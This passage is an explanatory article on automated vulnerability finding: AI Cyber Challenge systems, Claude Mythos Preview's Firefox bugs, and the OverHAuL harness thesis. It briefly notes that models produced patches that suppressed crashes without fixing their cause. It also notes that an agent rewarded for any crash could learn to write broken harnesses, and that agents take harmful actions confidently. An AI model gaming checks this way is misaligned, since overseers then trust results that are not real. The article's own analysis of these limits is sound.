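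For concolic execution in C, Atlantis used SymCC, an existing tool that compiles symbolic tracking into the program. Team Atlanta wrote its own engine for Java. The team says that SymCC and SWAT, a comparable Java tool, were not ready for large software and took substantial work to adapt, but it still concluded that traditional program analysis "remains essential".

Of the 118 inputs that passed verification in the contest logs, Multilang produced 84, the C system 18 and the Java system 15; the origin of one is unknown. These counts are only a rough guide to each system's contribution, because some logs were cut short and judges later rejected some of the inputs as duplicates. Multilang's large share suggests that its heavier use of language models helped, but it also contained fuzzers and a concolic engine, and Kim and colleagues' totals don't separate the contributions of the three. Nobody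 has published a run of Atlantis with the concolic part switched off, so the value of that part is unknown.

Theori's RoboDuck relied more on models. It began with a list of suspected bugs, filtered them partly by how much probability the model assigned to its own verdict, and then had agents try to trigger and patch them. It also submitted some patches for flaws it had not managed to trigger. According to Team Atlanta, three of these were correct, which is impressive for a system working only from the code. Atlantis could also have submitted such patches, but its team decided against it.

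This bold approach made RoboDuck less accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that only 62% of its proofs and 32% of its patches were valid, though most of the invalid ones came in bursts on a few challenges. It lost 16.3 points to the penalty and would otherwise have finished second. But it earned the most points of any system for proofs in Java, and the most points per dollar. It spent about $32,000 in total, compared with $103,000 for Atlantis.

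A third system, BugBuster, from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, was built around fuzzing and used models only in supporting roles, such as writing starting inputs. It spent $1,100 on models, while RoboDuck spent $11,500 and Atlantis $29,400. Yet it came second only to Atlantis in points for proofs. It finished sixth overall, largely because a bug in its submission code lost most of its patches. RoboDuck stalled partway through the contest, so the scores are not a fair comparison of fuzzing and language models, but BugBuster's result shows that a system built around fuzzing could still do well at proving bugs.

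Zhang and colleagues tested this by running plain fuzzers on the contest's 63 planted flaws, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each harness. Over three runs, the fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow a complicated format. Six of the finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzers missed. The researchers credit this mostly to language models because models were the main thing these systems added to ordinary fuzzing. That inference is reasonable, but the researchers did not test the techniques separately.

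Of the 22 flaws that the finalists found and fuzzers missed, fifteen were in challenges that supplied a set of recent changes, so a model could read the changes and write an input for them. Others required a valid spreadsheet or PDF, or lay behind steps such as decompression, where a random change to the input usually ruins it. The finalists missed two flaws in the file-transfer program curl that required several steps of encryption or bit manipulation, because the model's small errors added up. Solvers handle exact bit manipulation well, although they also fail on strong encryption, and Atlantis missed both flaws even though it had a concolic engine.

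Reliability mattered a lot in the contest. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that ran plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

Patches were harder to verify than flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents the triggering inputs and had experts review every patch that passed the automatic tests. Of these patches, 20 of 53 from Anthropic's Claude Code were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from a simple agent from Atlantis. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by setting an arbitrary limit on an infinite loop. Even the finalists with high accuracy got 16–21% wrong. Mayhem's patches had also blocked the consequences of mistakes without correcting them. A model can correct the mistake because it rewrites the source, but automatic tests don't reliably show whether it has.

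### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

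The most detailed outside account is Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, from May 2026. Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Fuzzers had for years missed one of the bugs, an overflow that occurred when a web page added more than 65,535 rows to a certain kind of table. Others depended on races between Firefox's processes, much like the flaw in ksmbd. Several would let an attacker who already controlled one web page's process break into the rest of the browser, a kind of flaw that Mozilla says is notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing.

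SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* was more cautious, noting that the official advisory credited only three vulnerability numbers to Claude and suggesting that many of the bugs were probably minor. Mozilla's later breakdown explains the small number of credits. Mozilla groups bugs that it finds itself under shared numbers, and the three credits were for earlier reports. SecurityWeek also relayed Mozilla's view that an elite human researcher could have found all of the flaws. Mozilla can give a bug a high rating without having a working exploit, because it generally rates bugs by symptoms, such as a sanitizer's report of misused memory. Its standard of proof is therefore lower than Mayhem's was in 2012.

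Mozilla had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for flaws by reading code, but this produced too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla attributes the improvement since then partly to better models and partly to a new system, built on its existing fuzzing infrastructure, in which the model writes test cases and runs them. The system discards suspected flaws that it can't reproduce.

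Anthropic's figures for open-source software also show far fewer false alarms than Heelan had. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. The reviewers focused on the more serious candidates, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The rate also describes the output of a whole pipeline, whereas Heelan counted a model's raw answers.

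Fixing the flaws has been much slower. Anthropic had told maintainers about 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had put the share for severe flaws at 75 of 530, or about 14%. It explained that many reports were recent and that Anthropic had probably missed some patches, but also that maintainers were overloaded and some had asked the company to slow down. The share was similar for the Mayhem group's Debian reports in 2014, at about 16%.

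### Have general models overtaken symbolic engines?

The evidence from 2026 favours general models for finding flaws in source code. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found at least 271 of them, while fuzzing and other older techniques found about 37 of the rest. The older techniques were at a disadvantage because fuzzers had been running on Firefox for years and had already found the bugs that were easiest for them to find, but that also makes the model's additional finds more impressive. Luo and colleagues' coverage results also favour models, as does the range of flaws that models found without anyone first writing out conditions for each kind.

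The case for combining models with other tools is mainly that doing so reduced false alarms. Mozilla got usable results once its models could run test cases, and the AI Cyber Challenge finalists used fuzzers and sanitizers to check what their models produced. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* argues that running a program is a much cheaper check than a mathematical proof, and that relying on agents' reasoning alone across millions of lines is too expensive and error-prone. Mozilla's practice partly supports the second point, since it assigned each job a single file to search. Zhang and colleagues, writing after Mythos Preview appeared, still see hallucination as a basic limit of systems that use models alone, though they expect better models to allow simpler designs.

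These two readings are compatible, since one is mostly about finding flaws and the other about confirming them. There is strong evidence that models benefit from running the program, but much weaker evidence that they need a constraint solver. Most of the evidence for a solver comes from *Symbolon*, which used the model to make the solver's work easier. The research experiments and DARPA's final all used source code, so they show little about how the two approaches would compare on binaries without source code, which the Carnegie Mellon group built Mayhem to analyze.

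## What has Avgerinos said and done about language models?

Avgerinos is now an assistant professor in the Department of Informatics at the University of Athens. On his home page, he describes ForAllSecure as part of his past and writes that he prefers "doing over talking, practice over theory". His clearest public statement about language models is one sentence on *Thesis Requirements*, his page for prospective thesis students, where he writes that he is "extremely interested" in combining symbolic tools with recent advances in AI, including language models, to create new capabilities. Searches for his name in English and Greek found no talk or interview in which he discusses the AI Cyber Challenge, Claude Mythos Preview or AI risk.

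### The tools he proposes

Below that sentence, Avgerinos lists 24 project ideas under the heading "Neurosymbolic tools". Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network, here a language model, with symbolic tools such as solvers and program analysers. Most of the ideas are only a few words long, so they show which problems he would like students to work on but rarely how to approach them.

Several of them cover jobs that Mayhem did with symbolic methods and fuzzing, such as generating exploits and patching flaws. Others cover work that Mayhem's developers had to do themselves. A "triager engine", for instance, would presumably sort crashes by cause and seriousness, which takes people a lot of time after a successful fuzzing run. An "autoharnessing engine" would write the harnesses that a fuzzer needs to test a library.

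Decompilation, also on the list, means turning a binary back into readable source code. Compilers usually discard the names and comments that made the original readable. A language model can suggest plausible replacements, but it may also change what the code does. Another entry, "program equivalence", means determining whether two programs behave the same way. A tool that could do this would catch such changes.

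Two of the projects Avgerinos suggests concern the constraint solver. One is to solve formulas in SMT-LIB, the standard language in which symbolic tools commonly write their conditions, and the other is to rewrite those formulas automatically. Rewriting can help because a solver may handle one version of a formula much faster than an equivalent one. If a language model did the rewriting, the tool could check any solution against the original formula, but an answer of "no solution" might only mean that the model had accidentally removed the solutions. *Symbolon* used a model similarly, but to rewrite the program instead of the formula.

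Elsewhere on the page, Avgerinos proposes better benchmarks for machine-learning projects that look for vulnerabilities. He doesn't say what is wrong with the existing ones.

Only some of his students' work is on language models. Two of the six theses he lists as completed in 2025 have language models in their titles. A third, Pivot, generates exploits for a classic kind of memory overflow, much as Mayhem did in 2012, but its title calls the method "blackbox", which normally means working without seeing the program's internals. The 12 active projects include one on how veritesting should merge paths, and others on fuzzing and on emulating the software inside devices.

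Besides OverHAuL, described below, two projects on the page apply AI to tasks covered in earlier sections. PAUL, completed in October 2025, is about automating patches with language models. AI Shield, still active, is about automatically verifying the findings of static analysis, which tends to produce many false alarms.

Avgerinos writes that he and his students usually work out a topic together, and that he encourages them to bring their own ideas, so a thesis is weaker evidence of his interests than the list he wrote himself. But harness writing and patching appear in both the theses and the list, so the students who produced those results were working on topics that he has also chosen.

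### OverHAuL

Konstantinos Chousos (2025), in *OverHAuL*, describes a program that writes fuzzing harnesses for C libraries. It was his bachelor's thesis, and Avgerinos supervised it.

A library is a collection of functions for other programs to use, so it usually can't run by itself. Before a fuzzer can test one, somebody has to write a harness that takes the fuzzer's bytes, turns them into suitable arguments and calls one of the library's functions. Writing a harness requires some understanding of the library, and Chousos considers this work a major reason more developers don't use fuzzing. Most of the tools he surveyed needed an existing harness or sample programs that used the library, but OverHAuL needs only a link to the library's source code.

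It begins by running Flawfinder, an older tool that searches C code for risky functions. It then splits the source into individual functions and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so functions with similar meanings get similar numbers. Chousos calls the resulting database a "codebase oracle". A language-model agent can query it for, say, functions that copy text without checking its length, and it returns the five closest matches. This lets the agent explore a library without reading all of it at once.

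Three agents share the work:

- The generator explores the library, chooses a function to test and writes a first harness.
- The fixer receives any harness that fails to compile, along with the compiler's error messages, and repairs it.
- The improver receives any harness that compiles but fails when OverHAuL runs it, along with the reason for the failure.

OverHAuL compiles each harness with sanitizers and runs it under a fuzzer. A harness passes if it leaks no memory and either produces an input that causes a crash or runs for a minimum time. Any crashing input must contain at least one byte. If the harness fails, OverHAuL sends it back to an agent, and the cycle can repeat up to ten times.

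Chousos calls OverHAuL neurosymbolic, using the term broadly, because its model can use a tool for exploring source code. OverHAuL has no constraint solver and does no symbolic execution, so its method is much less like Mayhem's than the label might suggest.

Chousos tested it in June and July 2025 on ten C libraries, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini model. He picked nine at random from a catalogue of C packages, after excluding those with unusual dependencies. The tenth was dateparse, a library for reading dates. The libraries ranged from 55 to 3,632 lines of code and totaled about 8,250, roughly half the size of the smallest project in the AI Cyber Challenge final.

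In this test, a harness counted as a success only if it led to a crash within five minutes and Chousos confirmed by hand that the fault was in the library. The standard is strict in one way, because a good harness counts as a failure if the library has no bug to find.

Chousos reports 65 successes, a rate of 81.25%. That implies 80 attempts, or eight runs over the same ten libraries. Every harness eventually compiled. The failed harnesses either found no crash in time or crashed because of errors in their own code.

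The feedback loop made a large difference. In 42 of OverHAuL's 65 successes, the first draft failed and needed at least one revision. Chousos says that earlier versions, which made only one attempt, succeeded 28.75% of the time. That equals 23 out of 80, exactly the number of successes in the main test that needed no revision, so the figure probably comes from the same runs and not from a separate experiment. It still shows how much retrying helped.

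Two of the sample harnesses show why the manual check was necessary. In the thesis's example for dateparse, the generated harness copies a small internal function that stores the name of a month without checking its length, and passes arbitrary text to that copy instead of calling the library's public function. A 17-byte input overflowed a 16-byte buffer that the harness itself had declared. This shows that the function is unsafe when given long text, but not that the library ever passes it long text.

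The other example is worse. Chousos's slides from 7 July 2025 show a harness for mpc, a parser-building library, from a run that he counted as ten successes out of ten. The harness never calls mpc. It contains its own copy of one function, with made-up data types that a comment in the code calls "dummy definitions". It also has a bug in how it splits the input into three parts, which makes it read past the end when the input is only one or two bytes long. Fuzzers try such short inputs almost immediately, so the sanitizer would report a crash that had nothing to do with mpc. The thesis, finished later that month, includes a category for crashes caused by the harness, so Chousos may have removed this one from his count.

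OverHAuL's automatic checks would accept both of these harnesses, because the checks detect a crash but not its cause. Chousos recognises the problem in general terms, writing that developers need to know that a crash comes from the software and not from the harness. In his test, a person still had to determine this. A benchmark that counted crashes without this manual review would therefore overstate what the system can do.

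Chousos also acknowledges that OverHAuL handles only C libraries with a simple layout and can't use the build systems that most larger projects depend on. The model may have seen some of the libraries during training, although he thinks their relative obscurity makes this less likely. Harness quality varied from run to run, and he isn't sure the results would carry over to larger or more complicated software. He left an analysis of each run's cost and a fuller comparison with Google's harness generator, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, for future work.

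*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), a later paper by other researchers, presents HarnessAgent, which succeeded on 72% of its C targets at the first attempt and on 82% within three. A model without HarnessAgent's tools succeeded on 46% at the first attempt. These results support Chousos's view that a model writes better harnesses when it has good tools for exploring the code. They don't show whether HarnessAgent is better than his system, because the two were tested on different targets.

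### What became of the company

ForAllSecure later renamed itself Mayhem Security. On 4 November 2025, Bugcrowd, which organises freelance hackers to look for flaws in its customers' software, announced that it had bought the firm for an undisclosed price (Bugcrowd, 2025). CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing* reported that all 11 Mayhem employees had joined Bugcrowd and that Brumley had become its chief AI and science officer. Both accounts name Avgerinos as a founder, but neither mentions a role for him at Bugcrowd.

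By then the company was also selling a product for developers of language models. Computer Weekly's *Bugcrowd brings Mayhem AI to bear on ethical hacking community* describes it as a set of reinforcement-learning environments in which AI agents learn to run, break and test software on their own. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. An environment supplies the task, the software to work on and a way to score the result.

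Finding flaws suits this kind of training because a computer can check much of the result. If an agent's task is to crash a program, the environment can run the agent's input and see whether the program crashes, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation gets no reward. The check must be well designed, as the mpc harness shows, because an agent rewarded for any crash could learn to write broken harnesses. Bugcrowd named no customers for the environments and gave no results in its announcement, so it is unclear whether any major model was trained in them.

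Brumley discussed the work with Pandagle in *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer* around the end of 2025. He said the company was helping to set up training in which language models learn to check that their findings are real. He thought the field should concentrate on "how AI proves vulnerabilities, not just reports vulnerabilities". Mayhem used the same principle in 2012, when it reported only the bugs it could exploit.

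He drew the same lesson from the Cyber Grand Challenge and summed it up as "Don't break stuff." According to Brumley, Mayhem won because it could check its own work, while competitors installed broken patches or changed code for the sake of changing it. The scores partly support his explanation, since Mechanical Phish lost the contest because it patched indiscriminately, but Mayhem also benefited from a scoring system that rewarded doing nothing.

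Brumley, asked about combining Bugcrowd's hackers with Mayhem, said that people "have leaps of intuition that can skip steps, while Mayhem mathematically reasons". He wanted people to make the leaps and the software to work out where each path led. He did not say where language models fit in, but Heelan's experiment with o3 suggests that they can make some of these leaps too.

Brumley was more sceptical about AI in general. He said that it can be smart only about things it has learned in training, that agents hallucinate and take harmful actions with confidence, and that a person should approve critical steps. He said this before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and as an executive of a company that sells human testing alongside its software. Anthropic's models have since found thousands of previously unknown flaws, which shows that a model can go well beyond the particular bugs in its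 training data, but doesn't settle whether it can recognise an entirely new kind of flaw.

Brumley considers the hardest flaws to be those in which the code works as written but defeats the purpose of the application. His example is an online shop that creates a link for the recipient of a gift. If the buyer posts the link on social media, anyone who sees it can claim the gift. Nothing crashes and no memory is misused, so neither a fuzzer nor a sanitizer would detect the flaw. A symbolic executor could search for it only if someone had first written down who was supposed to receive the gift.
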